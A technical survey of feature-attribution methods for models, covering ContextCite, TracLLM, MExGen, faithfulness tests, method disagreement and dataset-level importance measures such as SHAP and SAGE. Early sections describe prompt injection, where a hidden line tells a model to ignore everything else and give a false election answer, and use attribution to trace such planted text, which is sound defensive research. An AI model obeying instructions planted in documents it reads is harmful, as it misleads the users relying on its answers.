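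Pruning the prompt, as in the AT2 experiment, exploits the same weakness. Keeping only ContextCite's top 2 to 16 sources improved answers on HotpotQA, as did keeping the top 8 to 128 on Natural Questions. However, this takes dozens of extra runs per question, which AT2 later avoided.

The clearest results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read, such as a line in a news article telling it to ignore everything else and give a false answer about an election. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score over 95% of the time, for both handwritten and computer-optimised instructions. Successful attacks are easy to attribute because one sentence almost completely determines the response. Ordinary responses also have a top-scoring source, so a person still has to read the sentence to judge whether it is malicious.

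### Many copies in a long prompt

Finding planted text is harder if the prompt is long and contains several copies. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid the same false instruction five times in documents averaging more than 10,000 words. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and measured the share of each method's selected passages that contained planted text. They gave ContextCite 500 ablations so that it would take about as long as their own method.

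| Method | Wikipedia questions | Stories | Meetings | Seconds, Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 411 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 404 |

When five copies of a text lead a model to a false answer, leave-one-out fails because removing one copy leaves the other four. ContextCite probably has a milder form of the same problem. If any single copy is enough to produce the false answer, a given copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random ablations.

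TracLLM finds the K most important passages by repeatedly halving the document until there are more than K groups of passages. It then scores each group as a whole, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in two, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it scores 8 groups of 25 and then at most 10 groups in each of five more rounds, so it computes at most 58 scores instead of the 200 needed to score each passage separately.

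TracLLM also changes how Shapley values combine marginal contributions. Suppose a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two sentences, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". A sentence contributes only when it is added after the other, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each one half of the credit. TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%, which would give each sentence full credit. It would also give full credit to each of two sentences that state the same fact. This is useful for finding every passage that could have mattered, but the scores no longer divide the output among the passages. TracLLM can also run several attribution methods and keep each passage's highest score.

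The table also shows that running the model on each passage alone was about as accurate and 100 times faster. On a second kind of attack, in which five of the 50 retrieved texts were false, TracLLM's precision was 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 for single passages and 0.74 to 0.83 for ContextCite. TracLLM therefore improves on ContextCite for this purpose, but its search is worth the extra time mainly when an answer depends on several passages together. Running each passage alone can't reveal such a dependence, as in the Alice example, where neither sentence supports the answer without the other.

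### Choosing the size of the input unit

A prompt can be split into words, phrases, sentences or passages. Smaller units give more precise answers, but they require more runs and separate words that affect the output together. The table assumes a document of 2,000 words and five runs per unit. Five is the lower of two ratios that worked well in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MExGen method.

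| Unit | Number of units | Runs | What a reader gets | Interactions that the scores miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 2,000 | 10,000 | Exact words, often meaningless alone | "not" with "bad" |
| Phrase of 4 words | 500 | 2,500 | Short pieces that make sense if the splits follow the grammar | One phrase with another in the same sentence |
| Sentence of 20 words | 100 | 500 | A complete statement, but not the part of it that mattered | Two facts in different sentences |
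| Passage of 100 words | 20 | 100 | A place to look | Two facts in different passages |

Interactions remain a problem with any choice of unit. A phrase can include both words of "not bad", but the two sentences about Alice still interact unless a single unit contains both. Sentences, the unit ContextCite uses, are a reasonable default for checking an answer against a document, because a reader can judge whether a sentence supports a claim. Words or phrases are more useful for a sentiment classifier, where one word can change the label.

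MExGen scores paragraphs or sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases and words and scores those. If a model answers "Where was Beyoncé born?" from a short biography, MExGen can first find the sentence about Beyoncé's early life and then the phrase "in Houston". In the 2,000-word document, scoring 100 sentences takes 500 runs. Splitting the top three sentences gives 60 words, and scoring these along with the 97 unsplit sentences takes another 785 runs. The total is 1,285 runs, compared with 10,000 for scoring every word.

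MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, also chooses the altered texts differently. LIME may delete nearly every word and uses thousands of samples regardless of the text's length. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time and scales the number of samples with the number of units. Removing only a few units keeps the samples close to the original, which matters when there are few samples. In tests on summarizing texts and answering questions about them, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that MExGen's scores could be more faithful than those of other methods, including rankings that language models gave when asked to explain their own answers.

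Any search that starts with large units can discard something important at the first step. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that MExGen can miss important words in a paragraph that doesn't get a top score. A paragraph might contain one sentence that strongly supports the answer and another that strongly opposes it. Their effects would cancel, and the search would never score the two sentences separately.

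The CafGa tool lets users choose the units themselves. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scores for whole sentences showed that the model relied on the restaurant's description and the customer's preferences, but didn't show whether it had noticed that steak tartare was the only dish. The user then isolated phrases such as "only dish" and found that they contributed strongly. The explanation's fidelity, based on how quickly the prediction changes as top-scoring units are removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

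Boyle and colleagues asked four people who work with AI to compare explanations from CafGa, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, which divides a text into spans automatically. The experts chose CafGa's explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. With only four judges, this is weak evidence, and it concerns how plausible the explanations seem. Users who redraw the units until the result makes sense may also be confirming what they already believed, so CafGa displays the fidelity measure next to the scores.

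### Scoring pairs of words or phrases

Another way to handle interactions is to score them directly. For two words, the interaction is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. For "not bad", this gives 6, the last term of the classifier's function. A method that scores pairs can report this 6 separately instead of dividing it between the words.

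Scoring pairs of phrases is most natural when a task compares two texts, such as checking a claim against evidence or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a claim about the Rodney King riots. Scores for single words might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for pairs of phrases can link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence, which is much closer to how a person would explain the verdict.

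In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans on one inference dataset and one fact-checking dataset. They used two models (BERT and BART) and three ways of computing scores (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients), which gives 12 comparisons. An algorithm built the spans by grouping tokens with strong links between the two texts. Because a pair of spans covers more words than a single token, the researchers gave every method the same number of tokens in each test.

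| Test | Best unit |
|---|---|
| Removing the top tokens changes the prediction | Single tokens in 7 of 12 cases, token pairs in 5 |
| The top tokens alone preserve the prediction | Span pairs in 7 of 12, single tokens in 3 |
| Agreement with people's annotations | Both kinds of pairs above single tokens |
| Helping a second model predict the first one's answers | Span pairs in 9 of 12 |

Single tokens are therefore better for finding everything the prediction depends on, and span pairs are better for showing a person a coherent reason. Sun and colleagues think span pairs do worse when removed because they include surrounding words that don't affect the prediction. Those words also make the pairs easier to understand.

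In the last test, span pairs raised the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. But that model also saw explanations of the test examples, and the words they highlight depend on the first model's prediction. Some of the improvement could therefore come from clues to the answer instead of a better understanding of the first model. On the fact-checking data, both kinds of pairs often preserved the prediction no better than random tokens did. Computation is another reason to use pairs selectively, since a claim of 15 tokens and evidence of 40 contain 55 tokens but form 600 token pairs across the two texts. It isn't known whether the same pattern holds for today's much larger language models.

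### Choosing the output unit

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so each pair of input and output tokens gets its own score. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an essay for practitioners, works through an example with 8 input and 6 output tokens, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores. It explains the output tokens in order, adding each one unaltered to the prompt before explaining the next. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200 would give 200,000 scores, too many to read.

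Explaining a single token works well when that token carries the answer, such as "yes", a year or the first piece of a name. To explain a longer statement, we can use its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log p(statement) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | documents, question, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the statement's tokens and r₁ … rₜ₋₁ is the response up to that point. Suppose the four tokens of a statement have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.11, which sum to −1.13. If removing a sentence from the prompt reduces the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the sum drops to −2.74. The sentence's leave-one-out score is therefore 1.61, all of it from the first token.

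Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and gradients can be added up in this way. In the case with 24 scores, adding the four scores for each input token leaves six scores, which explain the log-probability of the whole statement. MExGen divides the sum by the number of output tokens, which makes statements of different lengths easier to compare without changing the ranking of the inputs for any one statement.

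ContextCite's scores don't add up exactly, because it takes the log-odds of the product of the probabilities. In the example, the log-odds fall from −0.74 to −2.67, a difference of 1.93 instead of 1.61. The gap nearly vanishes for long statements, because their probabilities are usually tiny and the log-odds of a tiny probability almost equal its logarithm.

Ablation methods, unlike gradient methods, can explain many output tokens separately with little extra computation. Running the model once on a shortened prompt gives the probabilities of all the tokens in the existing response, so the same runs can be used to explain one token, a statement or the entire answer.

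A score for the whole response helps identify which documents mattered overall, as in pruning. Scoring a selected statement is better for checking facts, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split responses into sentences and scored the sources for each one. However, the response text before the selected sentence stays fixed during scoring. If an answer gives a date in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the model can copy the date from its own text, and the document that supplied it may get a low score for the third sentence, so the right sentence to explain is the one where the fact first appears.

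Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these models, MExGen generates a new answer for each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original answer. Some of these similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. CafGa samples ten answers per altered prompt and records how many pass a test set by the user, such as containing the word "no". The two approaches explain slightly different things, because a similarity score can fall when the model changes its wording, while CafGa's test registers only a change in the feature the user chose.

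## Checking scores given to input features

An attribution method returns scores for any model, even if they describe it badly, so a user should test them before relying on them. The user should first run a quick test that can rule a method out, then measure how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test to run first, which compares the scores before and after the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so scores that stay the same can't reflect what the trained network learned.

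Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, gave the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

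In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so a handwritten digit on a background of zeros keeps its shape in every map, whatever the weights are. Comparing signed scores numerically is therefore a better check than judging the maps by eye.

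Another version, which takes more compute, shuffles the training labels and trains a new model, which can only memorise them. The new model's scores should again differ from those of the real model.

The results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. When an image contains a single object, a good map and an outline of the object can look alike. Passing doesn't prove that a method is good, either. Plain gradients with their signs reversed would pass, although every score would have the wrong sign.

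### Deleting and keeping the top-scoring words

The next test checks whether the top-scoring words affect the prediction. Let r be the set of top-scoring words, such as the top 20%, and f the probability of the predicted label. Then

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Good scores give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the evidence for each answer, made both measures standard.

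The classifier gives "not bad" a 0.88 probability of being positive. If r is "not", removing it lowers the probability to 0.05 and keeping it alone lowers the probability to 0.27, so comprehensiveness is 0.83 and sufficiency is 0.61. If r is "bad", the two scores swap and both are worse, so "not" is the better first choice, though neither word is sufficient alone.

Both measures use only the order of the scores. Leave-one-out (5, 3), LIME (3, 1) and Shapley values (2, 0) all rank "not" first, so each measure gives the same result for all three.

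### Predicting the effects of many ablations

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores' sizes as well. Make n random ablations, where vᵢⱼ is 1 if ablation i keeps unit j and 0 if it removes it. Then

LDS = rank correlation between f(vᵢ) and Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ, over i = 1 … n

where wⱼ is the score of unit j and f(vᵢ) is the measured output, usually the log-odds. A related measure, infidelity, is the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured falls in output. Sarpong and Commey include it among the main tests of faithfulness.

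"Not bad" has three possible removals. The LDS in the table also counts the full review.

| Words removed | Measured fall in log-odds | Leave-one-out (5, 3) | LIME (3, 1) | Shapley (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "bad" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Infidelity | | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| LDS | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Shapley values score best on LDS, and LIME scores best on infidelity. If we removed only one word at a time, leave-one-out would be perfect. Which method scores best can therefore depend on the test, so users should test on the kind of change they care about.

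All three LDS values are low because the words interact, and no pair of scores could give an LDS above 0.45 here. A low LDS can therefore occur because the output isn't a sum of separate contributions, not only because the scores are badly estimated. Methods such as ContextCite, which fit their scores to ablations, also need to be tested on ablations that weren't used in the fit. Applying the same formula to training data requires retraining the model for each ablation.

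### When deletion misleads

Deleting words can produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability of "positive" falls after a deletion, the deleted words may have been evidence for that prediction, or the model may handle broken sentences badly. In the second case, deleting unimportant words could lower the probability just as much.

Retraining is one remedy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

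1. Score the features of every input in the dataset.
2. Remove the top-scoring share, such as 30%, from each input.
3. Train a new model on the altered data, repeating the training five times to average out chance.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Good scores should cause a larger drop.

The new model is trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But it may also learn to use features that the original model didn't use. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses.

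ROAR also favours blurry maps. On small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when pixels were removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients, accuracy held until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, then showed that processing a finished map without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR result, even though this can't add information about the model. They traced the improvement to the bias towards blur, so some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its smooth maps.

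Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B to fill in randomly masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input for it. This solves the problem for Steerling-8B, but not for users who need to explain an ordinary language model.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

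Even with suitable replacements, a comparison is unfair if one method leaves more of the text in place. Huang and Chan found this flaw in a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, but only 18 to 21 with scores from four gradient-based methods. The random scores got a better sufficiency result (0.132 against at most 0.089, where higher is better) because the model saw more text.

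Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the m tokens:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. To keep 60% of the tokens, α must be ½, which changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.4. These average 0.60 and stay in the same order. With this correction, the gradient methods still beat random scores on sufficiency. The correction equalises the amount of text, but the altered inputs are still unnatural because the test replaces the hidden tokens' embeddings with zeros.

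### ICE and the comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, combine two ways of altering the text with a comparison against random words. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other examples, leaving out words that give away a label. For each way of altering the text, they compute the share of the prediction that survives:

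Retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)]

where s is the prediction score. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the top-scoring tokens beat, so scores with no information would get about 50%.

In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for "positive" and an empty input 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

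| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model sees | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful, although the second result's 68% is above their 60% threshold for "faithful". One review is also weak evidence. Under deletion, four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the selected words, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. Under replacement, the p-value is 0.33.

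The main experiment averages win rates over 500 examples per dataset. It covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging short film reviews, judging long ones, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
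| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Neither deletion nor replacement is consistently stricter. For most models, deletion gave lower win rates than replacement on long reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it more. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between the two moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The result for Qwen on sentence pairs is more convincing because the two tests agree.

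Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random, 14 with gradients and 4 with attention. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to chance, but the lowest was 29.5%. In some short reviews, the gradient method selected "a" and missed the adjectives, and every random set did better. Deletion scores alone can hide such failures. In a related test on written reasoning, the steps selected for Llama-70B's news classifications beat only 36% of random sets, even though removing them gave a comprehensiveness of 0.96, which looks excellent on its own.

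Scores that agreed more with human judgment were not measurably more faithful. For three models on the sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top-scoring tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as evidence. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was always below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were large enough to make a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely, but too small to rule out a weaker one.

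These results concern simple versions of both methods. The attention scores average all layers and heads, unlike AT2's, and Basu and Chakraborty didn't test integrated gradients on the larger models. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels, so explaining those predictions has little value. On short reviews, attention's win rate with GPT-2 ranged from 43% to 73% across five wordings of the prompt, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

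### When methods disagree

Users often run several methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. Most thought that the sizes of scores couldn't be compared across methods.

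Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one method ranks three words "not, bad, film" and another ranks them "bad, not, film", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Coarser units may therefore reduce disagreement, although the two comparisons also used different methods.

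When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. Sarpong and Commey instead suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. They then recommend comparing the methods' reference inputs and definitions of an absent feature, and running each method with more samples or steps to see whether its scores settle. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. A plain gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

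*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree on them. This gives users more consistent explanations, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share the same error.

### The impossibility theorem

As the earlier loan example showed, a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that raising the feature would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with two common properties, completeness and linearity, are unreliable for predicting the effect of changing a feature. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

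Two models with one feature each show the problem. For both, the reference input is 0 and the real input is 1. Model A's output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature goes from 0 to ½, then rises back to 0 at 1 and keeps rising. Model B's output is the negative of A's. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0), so the score is 0 for both models, even though raising the feature slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's.

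The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

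For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is then a model that has both. Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise a falling output with probability 0.9, its guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one is at most 0.1, a trade-off that random guessing can also achieve.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the theorem's examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, at predicting the direction of the effect and at identifying features with a large effect. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular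 datasets, but no method did well on images.

All these methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, five random trials detect such an effect for one feature with at least 92% probability (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten features changed together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials.

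The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that can only be present or absent, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values. It also doesn't prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests it does. The theorem's practical lesson is to choose the question first and, where possible, test the answer directly.

### What to report with feature scores

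Scores can't be interpreted without knowing the choices behind them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, shown here with their example of a credit model explained by TreeSHAP.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| Units, and any processing of the scores | 14 table columns |
| Reference inputs | 1,000 rows from the training data |
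| Meaning of "absent" | Marginal value function |
| Path or sampling scheme | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Randomisation test | Similarity below 0.1 to scores from a randomised model |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise |
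| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The checklist also requires a measure of stability, such as how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, but the example omits it. For language models, the first item should include the exact prompt, because GPT-2's results depended so much on its wording. Basu and Chakraborty would add results from at least two ways of altering the input and a comparison with random sets of equal size. Without that comparison, a report could satisfy all ten items and still present scores that do worse than chance.

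## Summarising feature scores over a whole dataset

An explanation of one prediction shows little about which features a model relies on across thousands of inputs. To measure this, researchers usually score the features on many inputs and combine the scores for each feature. The result depends on how they combine the scores and on whether the scores explain the model's output or its accuracy.

Suppose a model predicts how many days a parcel's delivery time will differ from the average. Parcels sent by sea take 3 days longer than average, parcels sent by air take 3 days less, and the colour of the box makes no difference. The model predicts the route's effect correctly, but it also adds 2 days for a brown box and subtracts 2 for a white one. Half the parcels go by sea and half by air, and each route has equal numbers of brown and white boxes. Relative to the average parcel, the route scores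 +3 for sea and −3 for air, and the colour scores +2 for brown and −2 for white.

### Means, absolute means and distributions

The colour's mean score is 0 because its positive and negative scores cancel. Its mean absolute score is 2, which better describes how much the colour moves the predictions. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the mean over the dataset is zero however large the weight is. The mean is more useful within a group, such as brown boxes, where it is +2 and shows the direction of the effect.

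Bar charts of SHAP scores normally show the mean absolute score, which mixes how large an effect is with how often it occurs. A feature that scores 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1, the same as a feature that scores 0.1 on every input. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) therefore plots one dot per input, placed by its score and coloured by the feature's value. In a model of mortality based on health records, many medical tests had short bars but long tails of dots on the side of higher risk, because they greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

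Averages can also hide subgroups. In the same study, a plot of scores against blood pressure showed that a high reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. If the user knows which groups matter, the simplest remedy is a separate summary for each. Otherwise, clustering people by their scores can find groups whose predictions are similar for similar reasons.

### Errors that averaging keeps

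Averaging over many inputs cancels random errors in the mean score, but not in the mean absolute score. Suppose a feature's true score is always 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean absolute score will settle near 0.40 however many inputs we use, and only more accurate estimates for each input would lower it.

This may partly explain a result in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). In artificial data where the label was the opposite of one feature, LIME and another surrogate method overrated a second feature that had no effect. None of the methods tested, including SHAP, matched the true importance on average across all the datasets.

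People also use mean absolute SHAP scores to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even a score of zero doesn't make a feature safe to drop. In their example, the data points lie on a ring and the model's output depends on both coordinates, yet the first coordinate scores zero at every point. SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and Bhattacharjee et al. chose the model's outputs there so that the first coordinate's contributions cancel.

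Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the scores. They prove that if a feature's mean absolute score is small on the shuffled data, dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions. They designed the ring example to show the failure, so it doesn't show how often real models have this problem, but shuffling the columns takes almost no computation.

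### Dividing the accuracy instead of the output

None of these summaries uses the true delivery times, so none can show whether the box colour makes the predictions better or worse. Permutation importance and SAGE do use them, because both measure a feature's effect on the model's loss.

Permutation importance shuffles one column, leaves the others alone and measures how much the loss rises:

PIⱼ = E[ loss with column j shuffled ] − E[ loss on the original data ]

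Leo Breiman introduced permutation feature importance for random forests in 2001, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) extended it to any prediction model. The *Model Interpretation* chapter of mlr3book, a guide to R software, recommends computing it on separate test data, because the score depends on how well the model predicts new cases.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE. It applies the Shapley formula to the value function

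v(S) = E[ loss of the average prediction ] − E[ loss using only the features in S ]

so the scores add up to the total reduction in loss. For the parcels, take the squared error as the loss. Predicting the average for every parcel gives a loss of 3² = 9. Using the route alone gives 0. Using the colour alone gives errors of 1 or 5 days, for a loss of 13, and using both features gives an error of 2 days every time, for a loss of 4. Adding the colour therefore raises the loss by 4 whether it comes first or second, and its SAGE value is −4.

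| Summary | Route | Box colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 3 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 18 | 0 |
| SAGE | 9 | −4 |

By mean absolute score, the colour is two-thirds as important as the route. The colour's permutation importance is 0 because the model predicts equally well with real and shuffled colours. SAGE compares using the colour with leaving it out, so it is the only summary here that shows that the colour makes predictions worse. An auditor checking whether the model responds to an irrelevant feature should still look at the mean absolute score, since a harmless irrelevant feature could have a SAGE value near zero.

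*Explainable AI for Trees* computed SHAP scores for the loss of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. A feature recording atrial fibrillation lowered the loss at first but eventually raised it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long those procedures took. The researchers also deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The error was not noticeable in the overall loss, but the SHAP scores for one of the rooms changed sharply.

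SAGE values equal the average of such loss scores, but Covert and colleagues estimate them directly, with 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model. To test the values, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and correlated each model's performance with the summed scores of its features. The correlation for SAGE was 0.994 on bank marketing data and 0.487 on handwritten digits. Permutation importance is simpler and did nearly as well, at 0.992 and 0.486, so it is often sufficient for ranking features. Permutation importance doesn't show the direction of an effect, which is one reason to report SHAP scores beside it, as *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) does.

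### Correlated features

Shuffling a column can create combinations of values that never occur in real data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an extreme case. Two columns are identical, neither is related to the target, and the model outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0 and the loss is 1. Shuffling the first column raises the loss to 3, so a feature that carries no information about the target gets an importance of 2. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) found that free shuffling inflated the importance of the property tax rate and highway access in a standard dataset of Boston house prices, though the random forest was much less affected than the other models. Restricting the shuffles to plausible combinations avoids this problem.

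SAGE has a different difficulty. With conditional values, it can credit a feature that the model never uses, just as Shapley values credited the ethnic group in the bank example. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a flaw. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, reply that sharing credit with a proxy is not an error, because different measures answer different questions. In their example, the outcome is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z. With a correlation of 0.9 between Q and Z, the best possible model gives these reductions in squared error:

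| Feature | Used alone | Added after the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

Q adds nothing for someone who already measures Z and W, but it would help someone who has only W a lot. The algorithm Covert and colleagues use in practice relies on marginal values, so it gives no credit to a column the model ignores.

### Choosing a few explanations to read

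Instead of reducing the scores to one number per feature, we can read a small selection of explanations. SP-LIME chooses them so that together they cover the features that matter most often. It starts with a table W that holds the size of each feature j's LIME score on each input i, and gives every feature the importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

SP-LIME picks inputs one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered. This greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

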